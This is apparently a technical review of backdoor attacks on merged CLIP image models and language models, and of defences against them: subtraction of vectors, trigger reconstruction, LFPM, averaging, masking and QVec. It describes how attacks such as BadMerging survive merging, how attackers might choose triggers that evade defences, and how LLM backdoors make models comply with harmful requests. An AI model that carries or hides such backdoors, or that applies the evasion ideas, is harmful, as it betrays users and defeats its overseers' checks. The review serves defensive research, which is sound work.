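Subtraction nearly eliminated backdoors when the defender built the vector from the attacker's trigger. When the defender used a different trigger, subtraction usually weakened the backdoor a little and sometimes did nothing. Several things could explain this gap, and the remedy depends on the cause. For example, choosing a better trigger would help if the defender's vector points in the wrong direction, but not if attackers can always switch to a trigger the defender hasn't covered.

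### How similar the vectors are

The simplest explanation is that the defensive vector and the attacker's backdoor vector point in different directions. Pawlak and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between pairs of vectors on three sets of everyday images:

| Vectors compared | CIFAR100 | ImageNet100 | TinyImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary task vectors | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
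| Two BadNets vectors | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Two BadMerging vectors | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| One BadNets, one BadMerging | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

BadMerging still succeeded about half the time on ImageNet100 after a vector built from a white square was subtracted at a coefficient of 0.5. That is worse than the cosine of 0.67 in the last row would suggest. In an average of ten models, a vector with that cosine and the same length as the attacker's would cancel the backdoor completely at a coefficient of 0.1/0.67, or about 0.15. Part of the attack does not depend on the poisoned weights, and the vectors may differ in length, but the cosines may also be misleading.

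A backdoor vector is a backdoored model's weights minus a clean model's weights. If two vectors subtract the same clean model, both include the random quirks of that model's weights, and this alone makes them similar. For example, three models trained separately on one task, all equally far apart and none with a backdoor, form an equilateral triangle. The vectors from one corner to the other two meet at 60°, so their cosine similarity is 0.5.

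More generally, let w be the share of each vector's squared length that comes from the backdoor, with the rest coming from independent chance differences between training runs. Let ρ be the cosine between the two backdoor parts, which is what the defender cares about. The measured cosine is then

w × ρ + (1 − w)/2 if the vectors share a clean model

w × ρ if they do not

With w at 0.5, the 0.39 for BadNets on CIFAR100 means a ρ of 0.28 in the first case and 0.78 in the second. A vector built from a white square would be nearly useless against another fixed patch at 0.28, but a good match at 0.78. The choice between the two cases matters less for BadMerging, since any measured value above 0.5 means ρ is at least as high as the measured value in both.

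Pawlak and colleagues do not specify which models the compared vectors share. Their Sparse Backdoor Vector attack subtracts each of several clean models from one backdoored model. If they had compared those vectors with each other, both vectors in each pair would contain the same backdoor, and their cosine similarity should be 0.5 or more. The BadNets figures are lower, so that row probably compares vectors from different backdoored models.

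The mixed row looks more suspicious. If the vectors were built independently, the average cosine between vectors of two kinds could not exceed the geometric mean of the averages within each kind, apart from sampling error. That limit is 0.48 on CIFAR100, 0.58 on ImageNet100 and 0.55 on TinyImageNet100, and the measured values exceed it on all three. The limit is looser with few vectors, so this is only weak evidence that the mixed pairs shared something that the other pairs did not, such as a clean model, a random seed or a target class.

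The cosines of 0.50 to 0.67 therefore don't reliably measure how similar the white-square vector is to the BadMerging vector. Using a different clean model to compute each vector would fix this, because vectors for unrelated backdoors would then have a cosine near zero.

### Where the backdoor sits in the network

Two backdoors may also use different parts of the network. CLIP's ViT image encoders cut a picture into squares and process them in layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between the squares, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each square separately.

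*A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) splits CLIP's representation of triggered images into contributions from attention heads and MLPs. Patch triggers mainly affected attention heads, mostly in the last layer. Triggers that alter the whole image mainly affected MLPs, spread over several late layers. Some heads in the last layer were unaffected and continued to represent properties such as colour or location.

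If a backdoor mainly changes the weights of the components that respond differently to triggered images, subtracting the vector of a white square would mostly alter attention heads and leave a warp or a blended pattern largely intact. But He and colleagues measured the responses, and a component can respond differently because of a weight change in an earlier layer. Backdoor vectors are also not concentrated in a few weights. On a scale from 0 (all entries have the same size) to 1 (only one entry is nonzero), Pawlak and colleagues found 0.33 for both kinds of backdoor vector on CIFAR100, the same as for ordinary task vectors.

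Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, provide some evidence from the weights. They studied image transformers that other researchers had backdoored, averaged the difference in internal activations between triggered and clean versions of the same images, and called the result the backdoor direction, r. They then removed this direction from every weight matrix W that writes to the network's running representation of the image:

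W′ = W − r rᵀ W

Across 33 models, this cut the average attack success rate (ASR) from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. Every backdoor except Blend on CIFAR100 therefore depended largely on one direction. Each model had its own direction, and finding it required the attacker's trigger, so the result does not show that different backdoors share a direction.

The layers where the direction took effect differed by type of trigger. These models collect the information for classification in a summary token. For WaNet and two other faint triggers, the backdoor signal reached this token in earlier layers than for fixed patterns. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that a network can detect a faint distortion from any one square of the image, whereas a fixed pattern looks different in each position. They also tried to detect backdoors from the early layers' weights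 alone. This worked well for WaNet but failed completely for a patch trigger, so the two kinds of trigger change the weights differently.

The two studies would group some triggers differently. Blend would belong with WaNet in the first study's division because it covers the whole image, but with patches in the second's because its pattern never changes. A defender who wanted one vector for each family would first have to decide how to group the triggers.

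The trigger's location can't be the whole explanation. A white square and a BadMerging patch are both patches, usually in the same corner, yet subtraction still left much of the attack. In Hsu and colleagues' test, a backdoor triggered by a patch in random positions also survived the subtraction of another backdoor's vector.

### Target class and task

Transfer between BadMerging attacks was weaker when the attacks had different target classes or tasks. Pawlak and colleagues found the same pattern on the larger ViT-L/14, although transfer across random seeds was weaker there than on ViT-B/32.

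This seems to conflict with the results of Abdelraheem and colleagues, who used a vector aimed at "orange" to remove backdoors aimed at "river". Their vector probably worked because both backdoors had the same trigger, so it could disable the trigger's detection whatever the target label. When the triggers differ, the detection parts have less in common, so removal depends more on cancelling the push towards the target class. Two backdoors share that push only if they aim at the same class or similar ones.

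If this is right, the tests of transfer between target classes may overestimate how well vectors transfer. The five CIFAR100 target classes were all aquatic mammals, and pushing an image towards "otter" is probably much like pushing it towards "beaver". Transfer between "otter" and "pickup truck" could be weaker.

In language models, whether removing one backdoor also removes another depends on the attacker's goal, much as it depends on the target class in classifiers. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor with a known trigger in a model that already contained an unknown one, then trained the model to behave normally when the known trigger was present. This usually also removed the unknown backdoor if both had the same goal. But removing a known backdoor that made the model insult the user did not reliably remove an unknown one that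 made it comply with harmful requests.

A defender who guesses the target class in a 100-class task has a 1% chance of being right. Averaging vectors for many target classes might help, since it would shrink the parts specific to each label and keep the rest. Anything specific to the defender's trigger would also remain, so the defender would have to vary the trigger too.

The attacker may also target a different task from the defender's, because a merged model can classify images for several tasks. The weight change that pushes predictions towards a bird species in the defender's dataset may not resemble one that pushes them towards a car model.

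### How separate a backdoor is from ordinary skills

Some backdoors are hard to remove because they rely on the same features as the model's legitimate work. *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem and reports that networks learn a backdoor much faster than the main task. After 10 of 100 passes through the training data, the ASR was at least 93% for every attack measured, while accuracy was between 68% and 82%. The paper therefore treats training as two stages, with the backdoor learned first and the main task second.

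Write θ_b for the weights after the first stage and θ_c for the weights after the second. A backdoor is orthogonal if learning the clean task moves the weights in directions that do not affect the output on triggered images:

∇f(x_b; θ_b) is perpendicular to θ_c − θ_b

Here x_b is a triggered image and ∇f is the direction in weight space that changes the model's output on it fastest. If the network is approximately linear around θ_b, then

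f(x_b; θ_c) ≈ f(x_b; θ_b) + ∇f(x_b; θ_b) · (θ_c − θ_b) = f(x_b; θ_b)

because the product of perpendicular vectors is zero. The backdoor survives the rest of training unchanged. In practice, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues measure the angle between the average loss gradients on 1,024 clean and 1,024 triggered images, and count about 70° as orthogonal.

Linearity means that a single flat boundary inside the network separates backdoor behaviour from normal behaviour. The linearity score measures how well a straight-line fit predicts the change in the outputs of the neurons most involved in the backdoor when random noise is added to their inputs. A score of 1 is a perfect fit.

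The next table gives their results for a small convolutional network, ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR10. The last column shows the lowest and highest ASR that remained after four defences, each of which prunes or retrains the network.

| Attack | Trigger | Angle | Linearity | ASR after four defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Fixed patch | 78.8° | 0.99 | 0.9–3.8% |
| Blend | Faint picture over the image | 72.6° | 1.00 | 2.0–14.1% |
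| LIRA | Invisible generated noise | 72.8° | 1.00 | 2.0–100% |
| SIG | Fence-like pattern | 72.2° | 0.77 | 0.1–96.5% |
| WaNet | Warp | 65.4° | 0.82 | 1.3–2.0% |
| Reflection | Blended reflection | 61.0° | 0.88 | 27.0–99.9% |
| Composite | Combination of ordinary features | 43.0° | 0.68 | 52.4–94.9% |

Composite is the clearest case of a backdoor that lacks both properties. Its trigger is a combination of features that also occur in clean images, so there is no foreign pattern for the network to detect. Its angle is almost the same as the 42.3° reported for a network without a backdoor. The angle also fell, to between 47° and 53°, when a trigger worked only on images of one class, because the network then has to recognise the class as well as the trigger.

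Zhang, Cheng and colleagues conclude that defences struggle when either score is low. Reflection and Composite support this. However, all four defences removed WaNet, which has fairly low scores, and one defence left LIRA fully intact despite its high scores. The scores help describe a backdoor, but they do not reliably predict whether a defence will work.

A defensive vector's effect on another backdoor depends on how the two backdoors relate to each other, which orthogonality between a backdoor and clean data doesn't measure. A vector space with millions of dimensions has room for many backdoor directions that are all perpendicular to the clean task and to one another. High orthogonality to the clean task makes a backdoor easier to remove without damage once the defender has the right direction, but it gives no reason to expect that a vector built from a white-square trigger will point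 in that direction.

Subtraction is less likely to work on a backdoor with low orthogonality. The backdoor's direction depends on which ordinary features the attacker used, and a vector built from a white-square trigger is unlikely to contain them. Even subtracting the backdoor's exact vector would harm the clean task, because the vector overlaps with weight changes that task needs. Zhu and colleagues blame this kind of overlap for the poor results of subtraction in their tests, though they didn't measure angle or linearity for the attacks they used.

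### When the network is not linear enough

Subtraction also assumes that a weight change has the same effect wherever it is applied. Zhu and colleagues bound the error of this linear approximation for a mixture of two fine-tuned models in shares α and 1 − α. The error is at most α(1 − α) × M × d² / 2, where M is an upper bound on the curvature and d is the distance between the models' weights.

The bound comes from following the features along the straight line between the two models. If the features changed at a constant rate along this line, the approximation would be exact. Error comes only from changes in that rate, and changes near the mixing point contribute most. At an equal mixture, the bound is M × d² / 8, which has the same form as Song and Zheng's bound on the loss of an averaged model.

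The error bound grows with the square of the distance between task vectors, so it allows much more error in merges of different tasks. Two task vectors of length 1 have a squared distance of 0.9 if they are for the same task (cosine 0.55) and 1.92 if they are for different tasks (cosine 0.04). If the curvature is the same, the bound is about twice as large for different tasks. This may partly explain why subtraction did so much more damage to those merges.

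A defensive vector faces a further difficulty, since the defender measures it at one place in weight space and uses it at another. Let ℓ be the length of the defensive vector v, h the subtraction coefficient and D the distance between the defender's clean model and the merged model after subtraction. The effect of adding h × v to the defender's clean model and the effect of removing h × v from the merged model can differ by up to

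M × h × ℓ × D

This follows from the same limit on curvature, because the rate at which the features respond to v can change by at most M × D between the two places. A defender who trains on an unrelated dataset probably has a larger D than one who trains on a task in the merge, so they have less reason to expect v to behave the same way in both places.

However, the experiments with matching triggers suggest that curvature is not the main obstacle. The vectors that Abdelraheem and colleagues built mostly worked with little loss of performance, even on classifiers for other datasets and in merges of different tasks, so the networks were linear enough when the triggers matched. Curvature matters more when the match is poor, because the defender then needs a large coefficient, which increases the possible error.

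### The attacker's choice of trigger

An attacker who knows which triggers defenders use can choose a backdoor that vectors built from them do not weaken. Possible triggers far outnumber those any defender can cover, and the attacker needs only one that works. Zhu and colleagues saw a mild version of this when they altered BadMerging to evade their own defence and found that subtraction also became less effective.

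Even when the attacker doesn't adapt, a defence that works on familiar triggers can work much less well on new ones. *Perturb and Recover* (2026) tested defences that retrain a backdoored CLIP model on clean data. CleanCLIP left an attack success rate (ASR) of 14.2% for a standard BadNets patch but 62.3% for a striped patch. RoCLIP left 1.5% for a standard Blend trigger but 59.1% for one that blended text into the image. The paper's own method did better than both, but its ASR also rose from 6.3% to 42.4% with the striped patch. None of these defences subtracts a vector, but a defender who tested them only on the standard triggers would have greatly overestimated their protection against the new ones.

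The defender, who merges the models, does have the advantage of being able to choose a trigger after receiving the poisoned model. Iwahana and colleagues make this point about their own defence, in which the defender adds the known backdoor only after the attacker has delivered the model. They did not test attackers who design a backdoor with the defence in mind, and they acknowledge that such attackers might find one that produces different internal changes.

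Keeping the defender's trigger secret helps less than it seems to, because the defence works only if different triggers produce similar vectors. In that case, the attacker can build a similar vector from any trigger without knowing which one the defender chose. If the vectors differ, secrecy keeps the attacker from reproducing the defender's vector, but that vector is then unlikely to match the attacker's backdoor.

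However, attackers may not be able to avoid the shared direction. A backdoor has to survive dilution when models are merged, and BadMerging survives it by exploiting a weakness that all the contributed models inherit. If every backdoor that survives merging has to exploit such weaknesses, an attacker who avoided them would lose much of the attack success rate. Whether a defensive vector could force this tradeoff on attackers depends on what the backdoors have in common.

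### Is the shared structure in backdoors or in the pre-trained model?

The case for a structure common to all backdoors is not weak. Subtracting an unrelated vector reduced BadMerging's ASR in nearly every test on ViT-B/32, and the evidence from language models is stronger still. Iwahana and colleagues planted pairs of backdoors in a model, all with the goal of making it comply with harmful requests. For each trigger t and layer ℓ, they averaged the change in the model's internal activations h when they added the trigger to a prompt x:

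change at layer ℓ = average over x of [h_ℓ(x with t) − h_ℓ(x)]

In the middle and later layers, the changes caused by two triggers of the same type, such as two strange words, had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. For triggers of different types, such as a strange word and Shakespearean style, the similarity reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The similarity was useful in practice. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing a backdoor triggered by the word "BadMagic" cut the attack success rate of three other backdoors from 78–93% to 1–7%. Ordinary training on refusals, without the known backdoor, left the rate at 24–88%.

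The same may not hold for merged image models. All the backdoors had the same goal, and similar outputs tend to require similar activations in the later layers, as Iwahana and colleagues note. Different weight changes can also produce similar activations, and subtraction works only if the weight changes themselves are similar.

Training a second backdoor into the same model may create the similarity between the two. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) found that newly planted backdoors overwrote the responses of unknown ones, so that the internal representations of both clustered together. The clustering was incomplete until the researchers added a training objective that pulled the planted backdoors closer to each other. A defender who builds a vector in a separate copy of the model cannot create similarity this way, because that copy does not contain the attacker's backdoor.

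The shared structure could instead belong to the pre-trained model. A language model with safety training is still able to answer harmful requests, and every backdoor that makes it comply may use the same weakness. One result from Iwahana and colleagues fits this. Llama models with a backdoor triggered by a random string also complied with 33% of harmful requests containing "BadMagic", a word they had never seen in training, compared with 5% of requests with no trigger. For Mistral-7B the figures were 12% and 4%. The effect did not spread to "BadMagic" when the backdoor had no such weakness to exploit. When the backdoor made Mistral open its reply with a fixed insult, the random string always triggered the insult and "BadMagic" never did. The comparison is imperfect, since any reply that is not a refusal counts as compliance, while the insult has to be exact.

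The image experiments also mostly suggest that backdoor vectors aren't similar simply because they encode backdoors. If they were, BadNets vectors should resemble each other about as much as BadMerging vectors do, but Pawlak and colleagues found lower cosines between BadNets vectors on all three datasets. Adding a BadMerging vector should also strengthen BadNets, but they found no such transfer. Inherent triggers also worked in merges of clean models, whose weights contained no backdoor.

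Karayalçin and colleagues tested whether backdoors are related to adversarial examples, which are images with tiny pixel changes optimised to make a network misclassify them. They added such changes to clean images and compared the effect inside the network with the backdoor direction. In the middle layers, examples that ended up in the target class were clearly aligned with the backdoor direction for WaNet but not for BadNets, perhaps because the limit on pixel changes ruled out anything like a visible patch. Some backdoors therefore overlap with a network's weaknesses, but these networks already contained the backdoor, which may have created the weakness. Comparing them with clean copies would show whether the weakness was there before the backdoor.

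Two measurements with the same white-square vector could separate the explanations:

- Put a BadMerging patch on test images, classify them with a merge of clean models, and subtract the vector. There is no backdoor in the weights, so any drop in ASR has to come from an effect on the pre-trained model's weakness.
- Subtract the vector from a merge with a backdoor that uses a different injected trigger. Clean models do not respond to such a trigger, so a drop in ASR means that the vector acts on the backdoor itself.

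Both tests need a control that subtracts the difference between two clean models, scaled to the same length, because any large weight change might weaken a trigger patch's effect. The second test also needs an injected backdoor that survives merging. Pawlak and colleagues' combined BadNets vectors meet this requirement, with an ASR of 100% in merges of six models, but a slightly weaker version would make a partial effect easier to see. Repeating the test with matching and different target classes would show how much the effect depends on the label.

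If the vector beats the control only in the first test, it works by making the pre-trained model less sensitive to patches. Fixing that sensitivity once, before anyone fine-tunes the model, would then make more sense than subtracting a vector from every merge. If the vector also beats the control in the second test, backdoors have something in common besides this sensitivity, and defenders would have good reason to look for known triggers that capture it better than a white square does.

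## Defences that work without a known trigger

A defender who builds a vector from a white square is guessing about a backdoor they have never seen. They can do better by searching the suspect model for the trigger that activates its backdoor. If other models for the same task are available, the defender can also weaken any change that only one contributor made, which doesn't require finding the trigger.

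### Reconstructing a trigger from the suspect model

A backdoored model represents very different pictures similarly when they contain the trigger. DECREE, a detection method that Feng and colleagues published in 2023, searches for a pattern with this effect. Abdelraheem and colleagues use that pattern in place of the real trigger in their subtraction method, TBAR.

The search needs a set of clean images, a pattern, and a mask that controls how much of each pixel the pattern covers. At each step, DECREE stamps the pattern on the images and passes them through the suspect image encoder. It then adjusts the pattern and the mask to make the encoder's outputs more alike while keeping the mask small. The encoder's weights do not change, so the search is cheap. In a clean encoder, only a large pattern can drown out the differences between images, typically one that covers more than 10% of the picture.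 A backdoored encoder already has a shortcut, so a smaller pattern is enough. The size of the mask, as a share of the largest possible one, therefore doubles as a test for backdoors:

| Model | No backdoor | BadNets | Blend | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 14.74% | 2.12% | 4.45% | 9.23% |
| ViT-L/14 | 30.08% | 1.94% | 3.55% | 4.39% |

BadNets patches are easy to detect. But for WaNet on the smaller model, the pattern is almost two thirds the size of a clean encoder's, so a cautious threshold could miss the backdoor.

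The Blend trigger covers the whole image and the WaNet trigger warps it, so a small patch can't copy either one. DECREE finds a different pattern that sets off a similar response. A vector built from one pattern can therefore remove a backdoor planted with another, as long as the suspect model already responds to the first pattern. The model has no such existing response to a white square chosen in advance.

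The defender also needs the target class. To find it, Abdelraheem and colleagues stamp the reconstructed pattern on images and check which of the 1,000 ImageNet classes the suspect model predicts. They pair the stamped images with captions that name this class and use the pairs to build the vector as before. The next table gives their results on complete CLIP models, with the results of gradient ascent using the same reconstructed triggers in the last column.

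| Model | Trigger | ASR before | ASR after TBAR | CA before | CA after TBAR | ASR after gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | BadNets | 84.48% | 0.33% | 61.69% | 60.29% | 8.30% |
| ViT-B/32 | Blend | 99.67% | 0.90% | 61.39% | 55.56% | 76.40% |
| ViT-B/32 | WaNet | 93.12% | 0.64% | 61.32% | 56.85% | 35.67% |
| ViT-L/14 | BadNets | 99.93% | 15.28% | 74.89% | 74.26% | 49.32% |
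| ViT-L/14 | Blend | 99.94% | 1.20% | 74.76% | 73.68% | 99.93% |
| ViT-L/14 | WaNet | 99.80% | 0.00% | 74.76% | 74.42% | 0.00% |

On ViT-B/32, the main effect of using an imperfect trigger is lower accuracy. Removing the Blend backdoor with a reconstructed trigger lowered clean accuracy by 5.8 points, compared with 0.9 with the real trigger. On ViT-L/14, the BadNets backdoor still worked on 15% of triggered images after the repair. The repaired model had kept 99% of its accuracy, so the 98% floor probably did not end the search for a coefficient. More likely, the reconstructed trigger stopped working much earlier than the real one, which a defender without the real trigger could not notice.

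Gradient ascent is much more sensitive than subtraction to a poorly reconstructed trigger. With the real triggers it performed about as well as subtraction, but with reconstructed ones it left the Blend backdoor in ViT-L/14 untouched. Abdelraheem and colleagues attribute the difference to the fixed direction of the subtracted vector.

The method fails completely against BadCLIP, which uses an optimised patch, because DECREE does not detect the backdoor and so gives the defender nothing to subtract. This is worrying for merged models because BadMerging also uses an optimised patch. Abdelraheem and colleagues removed BadMerging using the exact patch, so their result does not show that the method would work for a defender who has to find the patch first.

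A reconstructed trigger can also suggest the wrong target class. When Abdelraheem and colleagues reconstructed a trigger for SIG, an attack that lays a wave pattern over the image, the backdoored model labelled the stamped images "television", but so did the original CLIP, which had no backdoor. They found the true target, "banana", by checking which class's score differed most between the two models. Subtraction then cut the ASR from 99.01% to 5.43% and lowered accuracy by six points. People who merge models can make the same comparison because they have the pre-trained model.

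### Learning the features a backdoor uses

Zhu and colleagues' defence, LFPM (Linear Feature Path Minimization), looks for suspicious activity in the merged model's features instead of trying to reconstruct a trigger in the image. It then trains a second model to resist that activity and mixes the two models' weights. The defender needs the merged model, the pre-trained model and some labelled images. Zhu and colleagues used 10,000 images from ImageNet-1K.

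**Splitting the features.** The image encoder turns each picture into a list z of 512 numbers. LFPM looks for 16 directions in this space, stored as the columns of a matrix U, and uses them to divide z in two:

suspicious part = U Uᵀ z

clean part = z − U Uᵀ z

Training chooses U so that the classifier can read the correct label from the clean part but not from the suspicious part. The argument for this split starts from the classifier being linear, so a change Δz in the features changes the scores by WᵀΔz, where W holds the classifier's weights. A disturbance that does not change a healthy model's answers must therefore have WᵀΔz = 0, which means it lies outside the directions the classifier uses.

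That argument describes the repaired model, but in the backdoored model the trigger does change the answer, so its effect can't lie entirely outside those directions. The split is better seen as a rule of thumb, supported by a test in which Zhu and colleagues left it out. Without it, the attack success rate rose from 1.13% to 3.86%, and average accuracy fell from 58.70% to 55.20%.

**Learning a prompt.** The next step replaces the trigger with a visual prompt, a short learned input that the network processes together with the picture. The picture itself stays intact. LFPM trains one prompt for all images by minimising

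d(clean part with prompt, clean part without) − d(suspicious part with prompt, suspicious part without) + spread

where d measures how far apart two sets of features are. The first term uses the pre-trained model as a healthy reference and keeps the picture's meaning in place. The second rewards a prompt that strongly excites the suspicious part of the merged model. The spread is the distance between each image's suspicious part and the average for the batch, so minimising it pulls the images together. DECREE relies on the same idea, that a backdoor sends all images to one place.

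**Training the anti-backdoor model.** Zhu and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the pre-trained model on images with and without the prompt, always with the correct labels. They merge this copy with the suspect model and train the result for five more passes through the data. At each step they look for the small change to the prompt that does the most harm, then update the weights to withstand it. Write θ_d for the weights of the anti-backdoor model and g for the image encoder. The loss uses a mixture of the two models' features,

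(1 − t) × g(x; θₘ) + t × g(x; θ_d)

for values of t between 0.9 and 1. Mixing the features is a shortcut that avoids building and running a separate model for every mixture of weights. It is accurate only if the features change almost linearly between the two models.

**Mixing the weights.** The repaired model is

θ′ = (1 − α)θₘ + αθ_d

with α at 0.5 against BadMerging and 0.8 against LoBAM, the attack for contributors who use LoRA. When Zhu and colleagues checked the linear approximation after training, it held only for α between about 0.6 and 1. The value they used against BadMerging falls outside that range, so the case for the method rests on its measured results more than on the theory.

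| Merge | Attack | ASR before | ASR after LFPM | Average CA before | Average CA after LFPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | BadMerging | 98.42% | 0.49% | 63.62% | 58.67% |
| Default | BadMerging, adapted to LFPM | 99.96% | 2.38% | 62.69% | 57.09% |
| Default | LoBAM | 86.12% | 3.84% | 58.36% | 54.45% |
| Second mix | BadMerging | 94.85% | 2.44% | 71.94% | 73.27% |
| Third mix | BadMerging | 100.00% | 10.40% | 82.10% | 80.73% |
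| Default on ViT-L/14 | BadMerging | 85.01% | 0.89% | 64.98% | 61.93% |

The 10.40% in the third mix is about chance level on CIFAR10. On the default merge, IBVS, the white-square defence, left most of the BadMerging attack in place and reduced accuracy far more than LFPM did. LFPM also reduced the trigger's effect on tasks the attacker was not targeting. The trigger changed the model's answer on 69.64% of those images before the repair and 9.85% afterwards. When two attackers each poisoned one model in a merge, LFPM lowered their attack success rates from 89.46% to 0.68% and from 94.34% to 9.84%.

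The five-point loss in the default merge is an average, and the loss varied widely between tasks. Accuracy on everyday objects, scenes and pets fell by less than half a point. Accuracy on satellite images fell from 62.16% to 45.66%, and on traffic signs from 43.05% to 33.28%. This may be because these pictures look least like the ImageNet photographs that the defender trained on. If so, a defender with a few images from each task could probably avoid much of the damage.

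Much of the protection seems to come from the prompt. When Zhu and colleagues gave the same prompted images to two general robust-training methods, SAM and PAM, the attack success rates were 10.03% and 4.42%. But average accuracy was only 40.55% and 46.72%, so LFPM's own training procedure mainly helps by preserving accuracy on the clean tasks.

For the adapted attack, Zhu and colleagues trained the backdoor to produce the target class from any mixture of triggered and clean features. Their printed formula for making triggered features resemble the target class would do the opposite, because it adds the similarity to a loss that training minimises. The attack raised PAM's ASR to 18.14% and SAM's to 32.30%, but it did not target the search for the prompt directly. An attacker might do better by training the model so that triggered images do not form a single cluster.

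LFPM took 1,153 seconds, or about 19 minutes, and up to 10.9 gigabytes of memory on a graphics card. IBVS used 5.1 gigabytes but took 3.7 hours, because it required training both a clean and a backdoored model. However, a defender could reuse a white-square vector on every merge that starts from the same pre-trained model, while LFPM requires separate training against each merged model.

### Diluting the backdoor with other models

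The defence that takes the least work is to average the suspect model with others. *Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora, He and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to propose merging as a way to clean a backdoored model. Its method relies on the same dilution that weakens a BadNets patch in a ten-model average.

They tested this on text classifiers based on the language model BERT. The main task was SST-2, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and the attacker wanted reviews containing a trigger to be classified as negative. They trained five backdoored models, each with a different kind of trigger, and averaged them with one clean model.

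| Trigger | Poisoned model alone | Averaged with one clean model | Average of all six | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words (BadNets) | 100.0% | 59.3% | 12.7% | 8.6% |
| A fixed sentence | 100.0% | 34.7% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| A sentence structure | 95.7% | 38.5% | 19.2% | 16.8% |
| Chosen synonyms | 97.9% | 66.1% | 32.0% | 21.5% |
| Words typical of the label | 81.5% | 58.0% | 47.5% | 41.4% |

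The figures are attack success rates. Those in the last column are not zero because the clean model makes mistakes and because some triggers make a review sound more negative. Relative to that baseline, averaging six models removed nearly all of the attack in most rows, and accuracy stayed at 92.9%. Averaging only the five poisoned models worked almost as well, because each backdoor was present in only a minority of them.

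Averaging with only one other model is much less reliable. When Arora and colleagues merged the rare-word model with a clean one trained on IMDB film reviews, the ASR was still 99.5%. Adding clean models trained on Yelp and Amazon reviews brought it down to 13.1%. With image classifiers, too, the ASR falls substantially only once enough models are merged.

The length of training also matters. Averaging a model backdoored for nine passes through the data with a clean one trained for three left an attack success rate of 67.3%, the highest of the nine combinations tested. Longer training, which an attacker can easily arrange, probably makes the attacker's task vector longer, so an equal share in the average still leaves a larger weight change.

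The model learned all of these triggers from poisoned data, and none was designed to survive a merge. Dilution has worked much less well against BadMerging, which was designed to survive merging. BadMerging partly survived the ten-model averages described earlier, and its ASR was 96.39% when Zhu and colleagues averaged six models for different tasks. Hsu and colleagues added clean vectors without reducing the attacker's coefficient and found little benefit, even against injected triggers. Averaging is still worth doing when several models for the same task exist, because it doesn't reduce accuracy and stops many simple backdoors. The models must share both a base architecture and a task, which Arora and colleagues list as a limitation.

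### Masking part of the task vectors

Instead of shrinking every weight change, a defender could remove only the suspicious ones. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, tried this with a method called DAM (Defense-Aware Merging). It multiplies every task vector by two masks before adding it to the merge:

θₘ = θ₀ + Σ λᵢ (M₁ × M₂ × τᵢ)

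The masks are multiplied with the task vectors entry by entry. Wherever a mask is zero, the merged model keeps its pre-trained weight, so masking subtracts selected entries of the task vectors. The first mask, M₁, removes changes that make the tasks interfere with one another. The second, M₂, is meant to remove changes that carry a backdoor.

To train M₂, DAM creates a stand-in for the trigger, a single disturbance for each task that shifts the model's answers on many images. It then improves the disturbance, the coefficients and the masks in turn. The method needs test images but no labels, because its loss measures only how unsure the model is. The loss is low whenever the model gives a confident answer, right or wrong. A backdoored model tends to be very confident about the target class, so the training objective as printed does not directly oppose a backdoor.

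DAM's gains were small. In a merge of six CLIP models, two of them backdoored, it reduced the average ASR on the two attacked tasks to 64.47%, from 70.83% for the most accurate merging method without a defence. Average accuracy fell from 85.93% to 85.23%. The ASR on satellite images was still 85.56%, although a clean model for that task gave the target label to only 24.37% of triggered images. With four backdoored models, DAM cut the ASR on the attacked tasks by more, from 44.51% to 33.95%. Training without the second mask raised the ASR over all six tasks by less than two points with two backdoored models and by nearly nine with four.

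Masking is probably hard because backdoor vectors are spread as widely over the weights as ordinary task vectors, so a mask that removes most of the harmful changes also removes many useful ones.

Yang, Tang and colleagues also compared DAM with averaging. They merged two backdoored models, a clean model for each backdoored model's task, and four other clean models. Averaging gave an ASR of 29.51% and an accuracy of 83.81%, while DAM gave 24.52% and 85.79%. An extra clean model per task therefore helped more than DAM's masks did.

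When the DAM researchers added BadMerging to their merges, DAM's average ASR rose only from 35.77% to 36.35% with two backdoored models and from 36.06% to 37.11% with four. They count this as a successful defence. But the averages cover all six tasks and include the other backdoors, so it is hard to tell from them how often BadMerging's own trigger worked. Indirect evidence from SAU, a defence that trains on misleading inputs, is less encouraging. SAU came within four points of DAM's average ASR in both merges, yet in a later test by Zhu and colleagues it left BadMerging with an ASR of 63.00%. That test did not include DAM.

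### When the defender can measure the harmful change

For one unusual kind of backdoor, the defender can calculate the harmful weight change exactly. Quantisation means rounding a model's weights to a small set of values, usually with 8 or 4 bits each, so that the model needs less memory. Attackers can train a model that behaves normally at full precision and misbehaves once somebody quantises it. Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, propose a defence called QVec. If W is the full model and Q(W) its quantised copy, the defender computes

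δ = Q(W) − W

and quantises W − αδ instead of W. No trigger is involved, because the defender has the model on both sides of the change.

The effect is easiest to see for a single weight. Suppose that rounding allows only multiples of 0.1. A weight of 0.14 becomes 0.1, so δ is −0.04. With α at 0.3, QVec first moves the weight to 0.152, and rounding then gives 0.2. A weight of 0.12 moves to 0.126 and still becomes 0.1. In general, if s is the gap between allowed values, a weight rounds the other way when

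(1 + α) × |δ| > s / 2

With α at 0.3, this affects only weights whose rounding error was more than 0.38 of the gap. QVec therefore reverses the rounding of the weights that were closest to a boundary, rather than cancelling δ in the quantised model. This seems to be enough to break the attacker's arrangement.

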